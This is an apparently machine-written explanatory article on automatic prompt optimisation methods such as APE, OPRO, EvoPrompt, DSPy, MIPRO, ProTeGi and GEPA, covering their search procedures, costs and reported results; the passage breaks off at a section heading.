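# Automatic prompt optimisation for safer and more accurate language-model answers, and whether its gains survive model updates

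## What is automatic prompt optimisation?

Automatic prompt optimisation is a way to improve a language model's answers by searching for better text to put in front of the questions. A program tries different instructions and worked examples, scores each version on questions with known answers, and keeps the best one. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that turn input text into output text, stay fixed. The first widely known method was Automatic Prompt Engineer, which Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues described in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022).

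A developer who uses a model through a provider's interface usually cannot change its weights but can change the prompt. *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a tutorial for DSPy, a programming library that includes several automatic prompt optimisers, mentions that Shopify used prompt optimisation to move a task from GPT-5 to a small Qwen model at about a seventy-fifth of the cost. Developers can also use these optimisers to search for prompts that produce more truthful or less harmful answers, provided somebody can define a way to score those qualities.

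### The prompt and its wording

A prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide divides it into a developer message and a user message. The developer message, often called the system prompt, contains the assistant's purpose, the rules it should follow, examples, and any background documents. The user message contains the question. OpenAI compares the two to a function and its arguments in a programming language, since the developer message stays the same while the questions change. Optimisation changes the developer message. The examples in that message, called few-shot examples, are worked questions and answers for the model to imitate, such as three product reviews labelled positive, neutral and negative, followed by a fourth for the model to label.

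Fixed weights mean a fixed function from input to output probabilities. A different prompt is a different input, so a different output is no surprise in itself. The odd part is that prompts with the same meaning can give different answers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach this with a first-order approximation. Let h₀ and h₁ be the model's internal representations (long vectors of numbers) of two prompts that mean the same, and let y be the correct next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Then, approximately,

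|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where π is the probability that the model gives to y. On the right, the gradient term measures how steeply the log-probability changes as the representation moves, and the other term is the distance between the two prompts. If the network drew equivalent prompts together as it processed them, that distance would shrink and the answers would tend to agree. In Llama 3.2 3B it grew instead, from near 0 to about 70 across the layers. A large upper bound only permits a difference, so the more telling evidence is an intervention: when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the sensitivity went down. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, far below anything at the frontier.

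How much a prompt's wording matters in practice depends a good deal on how answers are graded. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between few-shot examples shifted accuracy by 30 points. In *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the optimiser of that name, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues deliberately searched for a damaging prompt. They found that adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 76% to 10%. But the model had mostly copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer, so the drop is weak evidence of how the prompt affected its mathematics.

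Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models with 12 paraphrased prompt templates. For Gemma 2, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates on a set of school science questions was 0.28 when the scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.005 when another language model judged whether the answer was right in substance.

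Wording still matters. In the same paper, human graders checked answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and for 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. Average accuracy can stay the same when some answers become correct and others become wrong. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found something similar across four models. The interaction between the phrasing and the particular question accounted for 54% of the variability per example, and a single template was rarely best or worst on everything. So an optimised prompt will probably correct some answers and make others wrong, and the gain is the difference between the two.

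### The objective and the loop

Stated formally, the task is to find

p* = arg max over p of E₍ₓ,ₐ₎∼D [ μ( M(p, x), a ) ], using at most B rollouts.

Here p is a candidate prompt and M is the target model, whose answers the developer wants to improve. M(p, x) is the model's answer to question x under prompt p. Each question comes with a reference answer a, and D is the distribution of questions that the system will face. The metric μ scores an answer, usually between 0 and 1. E is the expected value, or the average score over all the questions in D, and "arg max" selects the prompt with the highest average. A rollout is one scored run of the target model on one question, and B is the maximum number of rollouts the search may use. Agrawal and colleagues give a more general version for systems with several prompts. Their searches used between about 1,800 and 7,100 rollouts per task on Qwen3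 8B.

Nobody can compute the expectation, because D includes questions that no one has asked yet. The search uses the average over a sample of questions instead. It also cannot try every possible prompt, so the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) splits the design of an optimiser into a search space (which prompts it may consider) and a search strategy (which it tries next).

In a made-up example of one round, a swimming pool wants an assistant that answers visitors' questions from its leaflet. The staff write 60 questions with correct answers and use 10 for training, 10 for validation and 40 for testing. The leaflet doesn't answer a few of the questions, so the correct reply to those is "not stated". The metric is 1 for a reply that matches the key and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 100 rollouts. The search starts from the seed prompt, "Answer the question from the leaflet."

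Under the seed prompt, the target model gets 6 of the 10 validation questions and 5 of the 10 training questions right. In two of the training failures, it answers in a full sentence where the answer key has only "7 a.m." In the other three, it makes something up, such as a locker price that isn't in the leaflet. An optimiser model, the language model that writes candidate prompts, then proposes two revisions. Prompt A adds "Give only the time, price or number." Prompt B adds "If the leaflet does not contain the answer, write 'not stated'." The program runs the target model on the validation questions under each prompt and scores the replies. A scores 7 and B scores 8, so the program keeps B and starts the next round from it, with 60 rollouts left.

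When the budget runs out, the staff run the seed prompt and the winner once on the 40 test questions. If the seed gets 23 right and the winner 31, the gain is 20 percentage points. (A's improvement, incidentally, was purely one of format. Visitors would have understood the full sentences perfectly well.)

The optimiser model reads the training questions and can copy details from them into the prompt, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the prompt works on other questions. The validation questions are used to choose the best prompt, and the winner's score always includes some luck. A fair estimate therefore requires test questions that played no part in the search. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100, 200 or 300 examples, half to find failures and half to choose between revisions, over at most three rounds. It uses a separate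 test set only for the final prompt. Agrawal and colleagues give the optimiser the training questions and their labels, but only the scores from the validation set.

A real run in DSPy's tutorial works in much the same way. It optimises a haiku writer, with GPT-5.4 nano as the target model and the larger GPT-5.4 as the optimiser. The metric counts lines and syllables and penalises adjectives, articles and the first person, among other checks. Optimisation raised the score from 78.1% to 90.1%, above the 82.4% that GPT-5.4 scored without optimisation, though the tutorial mentions no test set. The prompt grew from one sentence to a long list of rules, many of which restate the metric.

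### How it differs from fine-tuning, soft prompts and writing by hand

| Method | What changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts by hand | The text, through a person's trial and error | An interface to the model |
| Automatic prompt optimisation | The text, through a scored search | An interface, a metric, questions and a rollout budget |
| Soft prompts | Learned vectors in front of the input | Access to the model's internals and gradients |
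| Fine-tuning | The weights | Weights and gradients, or a provider's training service |

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task. It can raise the same expected score as a prompt search, but it changes the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide, fine-tuning can use more examples than fit in a single prompt, and prompts can then be shorter and cheaper. It also tends to need more data. Agrawal and colleagues gave the weight-training method in their comparison 24,000 rollouts per task. Providers can also withdraw access. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs.

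Soft prompts are an intermediate method. Training leaves the model's weights frozen and learns "virtual tokens", which are vectors placed before the input (*Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026). It adjusts them by backpropagation, which computes how the score would respond to a small change in each number, known as the gradient. People cannot read the vectors because they do not correspond to natural-language instructions (*Modular Prompt Optimization*, 2026). One practical reason to search over text instead, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that commercial interfaces may not provide gradients.

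Automatic prompt optimisation resembles the work of a developer who edits a prompt, looks at some answers and edits again, but it uses a fixed metric and makes many more attempts. Sadrieh points out that both methods have to be repeated for each new task and that, because neither changes the model, its sensitivity to wording returns when the prompt is removed.

### Accuracy, truthfulness and safety

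"Better answers" can refer to three different aims. A prompt search raises whatever its metric measures, so it matters which aim the metric captures.

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Truthfulness means not asserting falsehoods, so a model that says it does not know is still truthful. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of guessing right. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.2 on average and abstaining scores 0, so a search on that metric favours prompts that encourage guessing. If a false answer scores −1 instead, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and abstaining scores higher. But a model that always abstains is useless despite being truthful, so Zhou and colleagues also considered how informative the answers were in their experiments on truthfulness.

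Safety concerns the harm an answer could do to people. A safe system produces no harmful content and leaks no private data. It also avoids over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because otherwise a system that refused everything would count as perfectly safe. An accurate and truthful answer can still be unsafe if, for example, it gives correct instructions for making a poison.

A program can check "7 a.m." against an answer key, but it is less able to recognise a veiled insult or a correct answer in unexpected words. Developers therefore often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Hua and colleagues gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the response, and had it decide whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning. Its verdicts agreed closely with the majority votes of human graders. A judge can also score responses against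 a rubric, which is a looser method. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a judge score responses to 132,000 prompts from 1 to 100, weighting accuracy at 30%, relevance at 25%, completeness at 20%, clarity at 15% and practical value at 10%. A response with the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would still get about 70, and harmfulness is not part of the score. The scale is reasonable for studying wording, as they used it, but would be risky as the only target of a search.

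### Snapshots and moving names

The objective is defined for a single fixed model M, but providers keep replacing their models. OpenAI recommends tying production systems to a snapshot, a fixed version of a model that developers can request by name, because even snapshots from the same family can respond differently to a prompt. Other names change which version they refer to. Google points its "latest" names at each new release of a model, with two weeks' notice by email. The short names of some older Anthropic models worked similarly, but since the Claude 4.6 generation every model name has referred to one fixed snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. Even with a fixed snapshot, changes to surrounding systems, such as safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally alter behaviour slightly while the weights stay the same.

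Choosing a snapshot only postpones the change, because providers retire snapshots. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose snapshot is dated 29 September 2025, on 30 November 2026. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the two models Agrawal and colleagues used for their main comparisons, is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI names GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Anyone still using a prompt tuned for GPT-4.1 mini will then have to run it on a different model, whether or not the gain carries over, unless they arrange dedicated capacity.

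## How does a search guided only by scores find better instructions and examples?

In the swimming-pool example, the optimiser model had access to wrong answers before it revised the prompt. In several of the best-known early methods, published between 2022 and 2024, it received sample questions with their correct answers and, in some methods, a list of earlier prompts with their scores, but no diagnosis of what had gone wrong. The target models in these experiments are long out of date, so the results are of historical interest, but later optimisers adopted many of the ideas.

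### Guessing the instruction from examples

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), introduced by Zhou and colleagues in 2022, has an optimiser model infer an instruction from examples of its results. The model receives a few input-output pairs (five in the main experiments), such as "cat" and "cats" or "box" and "boxes", and writes several dozen guesses at the instruction that produced them.

APE can ask a model for an instruction in two ways. In forward mode, the input-output pairs come first and the model continues the text with an instruction. This suits ordinary language models, which write from left to right, but the instruction always comes last. In reverse mode, a model that can fill gaps writes the instruction wherever the blank is, including at the start of the text, where instructions usually go.

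The program then scores each guess in one of two ways. The first is execution accuracy, which in most cases is the same right-or-wrong metric as in the swimming-pool example. The second is log P(a | p, x), the logarithm of the probability that the target model assigns to the reference answer a, given the prompt p and the question x. Zhou and colleagues expected the log probability to help compare poor prompts, because it can separate a prompt that gives the right answer a 10% chance from one that gives it 1%, when both would score 0 on accuracy. But when they compared the two scores on 24 tasks, execution accuracy agreed better with accuracy on test questions, and they made it the default.

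To save rollouts, APE first scores every candidate on a small subset of the training questions. It scores those above a threshold again on a fresh subset, updates their running averages, and repeats this until only a few are left. It then scores only those few on the whole training set.

The 24 tasks were small exercises such as forming plurals or putting sentences into the passive, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as the target model. APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all of them. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the human instructions. People had checked that the human instructions described the tasks correctly but had not tuned them to InstructGPT, so the result is little evidence of how APE would compare with a person who had the same number of attempts.

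Most of APE's advantage seems to come from sampling widely and then selecting. On every task, it beat an earlier method that generated an instruction without any search. Accuracy rose with diminishing returns as the number of candidates went from 4 to 128, reaching the human level at 64. Small optimiser models wrote fewer good instructions than large ones, but still wrote some that selection could find.

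Zhou and colleagues also tried further rounds, in which the optimiser model wrote variations on the best candidates so far. The average quality of the pool improved for about three rounds, but the best instruction tended to stay the same. The researchers left this step out of their default method because the gains were so slight. The gains were probably small because the model was asked for instructions with the same meaning as the best candidates, which can improve the wording of an idea but is unlikely to produce a new one.

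### Showing the optimiser model its earlier scores

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gained much more from repeated rounds in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. Their method, OPRO ("optimization by prompting"), keeps a list of past prompts and their scores. It shows the optimiser model this list with a few sample questions, and asks it to write a prompt that differs from all the old ones and scores as high as possible. In the standard set-up, the list holds the best 20 prompts so far, the model writes eight new ones at each step, and the program scores them and updates the list.

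In a toy problem, Yang and colleagues gave models a list of number pairs (w, b) with the error each produced, but not the formula. If the error fell from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models they tested to try (8, 4) next. OPRO relies on the same kind of extrapolation with sentences, which have no obvious "next" value.

The main test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the target model. The search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training sample. By the sixth step it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2% on the same sample. At step 107 it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test set, compared with 71.8% for the best human-written instruction, "Let's think step by step". Yang and colleagues report whichever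 instruction had the highest test accuracy, so the 80.2% includes some luck. But with 1,319 test questions, the standard error is about one percentage point, so luck is unlikely to explain a gap of more than eight points.

The OPRO study tested whether the list of earlier instructions mattered by having the optimiser model write 50 instructions at once without it. None beat the seed prompt, which scored 60.8% on the test set. The iterative search needed fewer than 50 candidates to find "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. On a second task, about sports, the difference was smaller, with 84.5% for the iterative search and 80.0% for the single batch. These results need not contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that extra rounds helped little, because their extra rounds asked for paraphrases, while OPRO asks for new instructions.

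The order of the list matters too. OPRO sorts it from worst to best. Yang and colleagues compared this with sorting from best to worst and with shuffling on two tasks, and on both it led to better final prompts and reached them sooner. Their explanation is that a language model's output tends to resemble whatever came last in its input, so it helps to put the best prompts there. Hiding the scores while keeping the order made the results worse.

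Small changes in wording still make the search erratic. On the GSM8K test set, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored 49.4%. An optimiser model that merges two good prompts can therefore produce a bad one, which is partly why it writes eight prompts at a time.

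### Small models as optimisers

*Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the GSM8K experiment with smaller models, using each as both optimiser and target. It compared OPRO's best instruction with the phrase "Let's think step by step", used alone and with two worked examples.

| Model | Phrase alone | Phrase and two examples | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
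| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

OPRO beat "Let's think step by step" with Gemini Pro, the one large model, but did worse than that phrase with three of the four smaller models. It did better with Llama 2 7B, where its best instruction was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with school arithmetic. That was also the best instruction OPRO found for Llama 2 70B, but it scored 11 points below "Let's think step by step". Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models can't optimise their own prompts. The starting point may explain part of the failure, because they followed the original set-up and began with a blank or generic instruction. If the search had started with "Let's think step by step", it could have kept that phrase when it found nothing better.

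They also found that OPRO depends on the hand-written instructions given to the optimiser model. With Llama 2 13B, four versions of those instructions led to final accuracies between 10.4% and 31.2%. So some of the manual writing had only moved from the task prompt to the optimiser's instructions.

Battle and Gollapudi (2024) report a more favourable result for small models in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*. They ran DSPy's optimisers on Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models and compared the results with 60 hand-written system messages, such as "This will be fun!" The automatic prompts mostly matched or beat the best hand-written ones, but only when scores were averaged over the questions used for optimisation and a separate evaluation set. On the evaluation questions alone, Llama 2 70B scored 70% with the best hand-written message and 60% with the automatic prompt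 in the largest trial. Each set had at most 100 questions, so the evidence is weak in either direction.

Today's small models are far more capable than Llama 2, so these results don't establish a fixed size limit. But the general difficulty persists. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) attributes the limits of such optimisers on hard numerical problems to a failure to grasp the problem's structure or to errors in carrying out the steps.

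### Mutation and crossover

Evolutionary methods keep a population of prompts, alter and combine them, and let the high scorers survive. In the swimming-pool example, the program kept prompt B and threw away prompt A, although A fixed a different kind of failure. An evolutionary search would probably have kept both and could have combined them:

- **Parent A:** Answer the question from the leaflet. Give only the time, price or number.
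- **Parent B:** Answer the question from the leaflet. If the leaflet does not contain the answer, write "not stated".
- **After crossover:** Answer the question from the leaflet. Give only the time, price or number, or write "not stated" if the leaflet does not contain it.
- **After mutation:** Find the time, price or number in the leaflet and reply with nothing else. If it is missing, write "not stated".

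Classical evolutionary algorithms swap and change elements at random, which would turn a sentence into nonsense. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has a language model make these changes instead, so that the new prompts are readable. Its population has ten prompts, some written by people. The chance of choosing prompt i as a parent is its share of the total score, sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ, so a prompt scoring 0.8 is only slightly more likely to be chosen than one scoring 0.7. Most of the selection happens at the end of the round, when the best ten of the twenty old and new prompts survive.

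A second version borrows from differential evolution, an algorithm for vectors of numbers that builds a new solution as a + F(b − c), where a, b and c are existing solutions and F is a scaling factor. In the text version, the model finds the parts where two prompts differ, mutates only those parts and works them into the best prompt so far. It then crosses the result with another prompt in the population. Wording that the two prompts share is left unmutated, on the assumption that it is probably useful because both prompts survived. When Guo and colleagues let the model mutate everything, accuracy on a task of telling subjective from objective sentences fell from 75.6% to 69.9%.

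Across seven classification datasets with Alpaca 7B as the target model, this second version averaged 77.1%, against 73.8% for APE and 71.1% for manual instructions. Some of the best prompts are oddly worded. The one for rating film reviews begins "Have your friend evaluate the movie they had just seen", and it scored 52.3%, against 42.9% for the manual instruction. A search guided only by scores does not select against irrelevant words unless they lower the score.

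*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also evolves the instructions for mutation. If P is a task prompt and M a mutation prompt, the new task prompt is P′ = LLM(M + P), the language model's continuation of the two texts joined together. One of the original mutation prompts asks for a rewording and adds "DON'T use any of the words in the original instruction there's a good chap". Another prompt, H, revises the mutation prompt in the same way, M′ = LLM(H + M). The program repeatedly draws two members of a population of 50, scores them on 100 questions, and replaces the lower-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other. After a mutation, there is also a 10% chance that the program replaces the task prompt with one from another member of the population.

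With PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with OPRO's 80.2%. Its winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Promptbreeder applies two prompts in sequence to each question.

Fernando and colleagues disagree with Yang and colleagues on whether an optimiser model can use scores. In early trials, they showed the model a list of prompts with scores, but it could not interpret the scores and mostly copied entries, so they removed the scores. In another operator, they sorted the list from worst to best but told the model it ran from best to worst, because otherwise the new prompt was too similar to the last entry. Both groups saw that new prompts tend to resemble the last entry. Yang and colleagues use this tendency in OPRO, while Fernando and colleagues counter it in Promptbreeder to keep the population varied.

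### Harvesting examples from successful runs

These methods all search over instructions, but a prompt can also contain few-shot examples, and DSPy's first optimisers concentrated on those. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the library, describes the basic procedure. The optimiser runs the target model on training questions, possibly several times with more randomness, and checks each final answer with the metric. It keeps only the successful runs, including any reasoning the model wrote, as candidate examples. A random search then tries different sets of these examples on validation questions and keeps the best set.

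This "bootstrapping" needs correct answers but no human-written reasoning. Reasoning step by step, GPT-3.5 scored 72.9% on the GSM8K test set with bootstrapped examples and 72.4% with examples whose reasoning was written by people. On the development questions, it scored 80.3% with bootstrapped examples and 63.0% with eight random question-and-answer pairs without reasoning.

The filter checks only what the metric checks, so a run that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning can pass. Questions that the model never solves contribute no examples. A looser metric can also let in useful examples by accident. One GSM8K program asked GPT-3.5 for an answer with no space for reasoning, and two rounds of bootstrapping raised its score on the development questions from 24.0% to 64.7%. The harvested examples had reasoning in the answer field, which the metric allowed because it checked only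 the final number.

### Choosing instructions and examples together

Suppose an optimiser has ten candidate instructions and ten candidate sets of examples. That makes 100 combinations, and a system with two such prompts, one to write a search query and one to answer, has 10,000. MIPRO, from Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, is a way to search such a space without trying everything. DSPy's later version is called MIPROv2. The algorithm has four stages:

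1. It bootstraps several sets of examples for each prompt, as above.
2. An optimiser model writes several instructions for each prompt, after reading a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some successful runs.
3. The program tries one combination at a time on a small random batch of questions. A surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of untried combinations, learns from each result and picks the next combination.
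4. At intervals, the combination with the best average so far faces the full training set. The program returns the best of those that have done so.

The surrogate is a tree-structured Parzen estimator. It divides past trials into a good group and the rest, and favours choices that are more common in the good group. If instruction 3 often appears in good trials with different examples, the surrogate will tend to pick it again. It can also detect that two choices work well together. Testing all 100 combinations on all 200 questions would take 20,000 rollouts, while 40 trials on batches of 25, plus four full evaluations, would take 1,800.

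The weakness of this design is that the instructions are fixed after the second stage, so the scores can't be used to improve them. Even so, MIPRO beat the other optimisers on five of seven tasks with Llama 3 8B, by up to 13 percentage points.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that bootstrapped examples were often essential for the largest gains. Instructions became more important when a task had conditional rules, such as when to answer "not stated" in the pool example, probably because a handful of examples may not include a case where the rule applies.

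Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, compared searching for instructions with searching for examples on more than 20 reasoning tasks. They gave each instruction optimiser the same budget of 32 prompt evaluations and took all examples from the target model's own correct answers. On PaLM 2, the untuned instruction "Let's think step by step" with well-chosen examples beat optimised instructions with randomly chosen ones. Even a random search found examples good enough to do this. Optimising both the instructions and the examples worked best.

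They also noticed that instruction optimisers sometimes put examples into the instruction, and that these contributed more than the rest of the text. For instance, one of OPRO's best instructions for a task about humorous misspellings of names listed three finished puns, including "Schindler's Lost".

The advantage of examples may not hold for newer models and optimisers. In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues found the reverse when GEPA, which rewrites only instructions, outperformed MIPROv2.

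### When scores can tell prompts apart

Every method so far assumes that a better prompt will usually get a better score. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out when that holds. Suppose a search scores N candidate prompts on K questions, with M answers to each question. The candidates' scores will vary, and the expected variance is

(N − 1)/N · σ²/(KM) + (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is noise from the randomness in the target model's answers. Here σ² is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, and the term shrinks as the number of answers KM grows. The second term measures the real differences in quality between prompts, which are the only part a search can use. Here pₙ is the true accuracy of prompt n, and p̄ is the average over all the prompts.

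Gao and colleagues measured both terms with Qwen3 4B. On a test of following precise instructions, the real differences were much larger than the noise, and optimisation worked. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, noise dominated and the training score stayed flat. (Their method trains the optimiser model on the scores.)

Gao and colleagues found that using more AIME maths problems made the search worse. A prompt that helps with one problem can hurt on another, so the differences between candidate prompts cancel out over many problems. Adding problems also reduced the noise in the scores, but the differences shrank faster. They therefore keep only the few questions on which candidates differ most. A prompt trained on just two AIME problems did well on other reasoning benchmarks, where training on all 30 had failed.

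Finding those two problems also required 61,440 rollouts on AIME, with 128 answers to each of 30 problems under each of 16 prompts.

### What a search costs

Most of the cost of a search lies in scoring. EvoPrompt makes one call to the optimiser model for each new prompt and then 200 calls to the target model to score it. A good estimate of the total is therefore the number of candidates times the number of questions per candidate. The published settings give very different totals:

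| Search | Candidates | Questions for each | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO on GSM8K | 1,600 | 261 | about 418,000 |
| EvoPrompt on text classification | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| DSPy's random search over examples | 10–20 | 150–300 | 1,500–6,000 |
| Instruction search in Wan and colleagues, per task | 32 | up to 50 | up to 1,600 |

OPRO's run could have stopped much earlier. The first six steps took about 12,500 rollouts and raised training accuracy from 60.5% to 78.2%. It took roughly another 211,000 rollouts to gain two more percentage points and reach the "Take a deep breath" instruction.

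Early filtering like APE's also reduces the number of rollouts. Suppose a developer has 64 candidate prompts and 200 validation questions. Scoring every prompt on every question takes 64 × 200 = 12,800 rollouts. With filtering, the program could score all 64 prompts on 20 questions (1,280 rollouts), the best 16 on another 40 (640), and the best four on the remaining 140 (560). This takes 2,480 rollouts, 81% fewer, and still scores the final four prompts on all 200 questions.

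The best prompt could drop out in the first round. If one prompt has a true accuracy of 75% and another 70%, and their errors are independent, the better prompt will score lower about three times in ten on a 20-question test. Keeping 16 candidates after the first round, instead of only the leader, gives the best prompt a good chance of staying in the search despite a low first score.

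## Can a model improve a prompt by reading its own mistakes?

The metric gives the swimming-pool assistant 0 both for inventing a locker price and for writing a full sentence where the answer key has "7 a.m." Reflective optimisers give the optimiser model the failed answer as well as the score, often with an explanation of the failure, and ask it what is wrong with the prompt. If the diagnosis is right, one edit could replace many trial-and-error edits. There is good evidence that these methods find better prompts, but much less evidence that they do so because the diagnoses are right.

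### Written criticism: ProTeGi and TextGrad

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) described an early method of this kind, ProTeGi, in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. The program runs the current prompt on 64 training questions and groups the errors in fours. For each group, the optimiser model writes four reasons why the prompt might have caused those errors. It then edits the prompt once for each reason and paraphrases every new prompt twice. From these candidates the program keeps the best four, called the beam, and expands each in the next round. Pryzant and colleagues call the reasons "gradients" because they indicate how to change the prompt, much as a numerical gradient indicates how to change a model's weights.

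To save rollouts, ProTeGi treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. At turn t, the program tests the prompt p with the highest value of

Q(p) + c · √( log t / N(p) )

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of questions already spent on it, and c controls how much to favour prompts with few tests. A prompt gets more questions if it is doing well or if the program still knows little about it. One of the four test tasks was to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. With 50 questions per prompt on average, the bandit reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.85 on that task, compared with 0.77 when every prompt got the same number of questions.

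Across the four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on the seed prompt by 15.3% and on a search that only paraphrased prompts by 3.9%. The first figure overstates the gain, because Pryzant and colleagues compare the best test score among the final four prompts with the score of a single seed prompt. In a larger comparison with 12 runs per method and fewer questions per prompt, ProTeGi beat paraphrasing by five percentage points on jailbreaks and by one or two points on the other tasks. Scores peaked after about three rounds.

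Some of the criticism was plainly wrong. One message in the jailbreak data asked for common child grooming techniques "for my school project", and the target model failed to flag it. The optimiser model wrote that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and changed the task to detecting messages about child grooming. That prompt would presumably fail on most other jailbreaks, so the search depends on the scoring step to reject it.

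Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) took the analogy further in *TextGrad*. It imitates backpropagation with written comments, working backwards from the evaluation to the answer and then to the prompt:

g₁ = LLM(answer, evaluation)
g₂ = LLM(prompt, answer, g₁)
new prompt = LLM(prompt, g₂)

In the pool example, the evaluation might be that the leaflet gives no locker price. The criticism of the answer, g₁, would be that it should have read "not stated". The criticism of the prompt, g₂, would be that the prompt has no rule for missing information, and the last call would add that rule. In a system with several steps, the comments pass back through each step in turn.

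Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to improve prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5. The program used three training questions in each of 12 rounds, and kept a new prompt only if it did better on the validation set. Accuracy on counting objects rose from 77.8% to 91.9%, compared with 84.9% for few-shot examples selected by DSPy. On GSM8K it rose from 72.9% to 81.1%, the same as with DSPy's examples. But the experiment didn't test GPT-4o rewriting the prompt without seeing any errors, so it can't show whether the gains came from criticism of those errors or from having a stronger model write the prompt.

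### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written diagnosis with an evolutionary search. The algorithm from Agrawal and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Score the seed prompt on every question in the validation set.
2. Choose a parent from the prompts in the pool, using the Pareto rule explained below.
3. Run the parent on a minibatch of three training questions. Record the scores, the written feedback and the execution trace, which is the text the system produced on the way to its answers, including its reasoning and tool calls.
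4. Give the parent prompt and these records to the optimiser model, and ask for a new prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same three questions, and drop it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
6. Score an accepted prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

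If the system has several prompts, GEPA edits them one at a time in rotation. In the main experiments, the target model was also the optimiser model, so it was reading its own mistakes.

The written feedback in step 3 comes from the program that calculates the metric. HotpotQA, one of the test tasks, has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and its feedback lists the relevant articles the system has not yet found. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the feedback lists the constraints that the answer met and those it broke. For code, the feedback could be the compiler's error message. This gives the optimiser model information that it could not get from a score.

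GEPA always prompts the optimiser model to collect niche facts about the task and any strategy that could work again, and to put both into the new instructions. The resulting prompts tend to be detailed. For HotpotQA, the seed prompt for the second search only named the input and output fields. The optimised version for GPT-4.1 Mini states that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, and that the new query should target what is missing instead of paraphrasing the question. It also includes a sample query about the population of Madeira.

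The acceptance test in step 5 saves a lot of rollouts. HotpotQA has 300 validation questions, so a rejected edit uses 6 rollouts and an accepted one uses 306. With the Qwen3 8B budget of 6,871 rollouts, GEPA could accept at most 21 edits. Validation uses most of the budget, so *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) proposes a variant in which accepted prompts can become parents immediately and full validation happens only once the pool is complete.

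Three questions are a weak test, though. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) followed 458 edits that had passed it in runs of GEPA and several variants. Only 233 of them beat the prompt they revised on the full validation set, and 171 did worse. For ordinary GEPA, 85 out of 150 did better. An edit that passes the test is therefore only slightly more likely than not to improve the prompt overall. *ESPO* (2026) instead looks for patterns in a larger set of errors. Its optimiser model sorts them into three to seven groups before it writes an edit, although the results on HotpotQA were about level with GEPA's.

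### Choosing a parent

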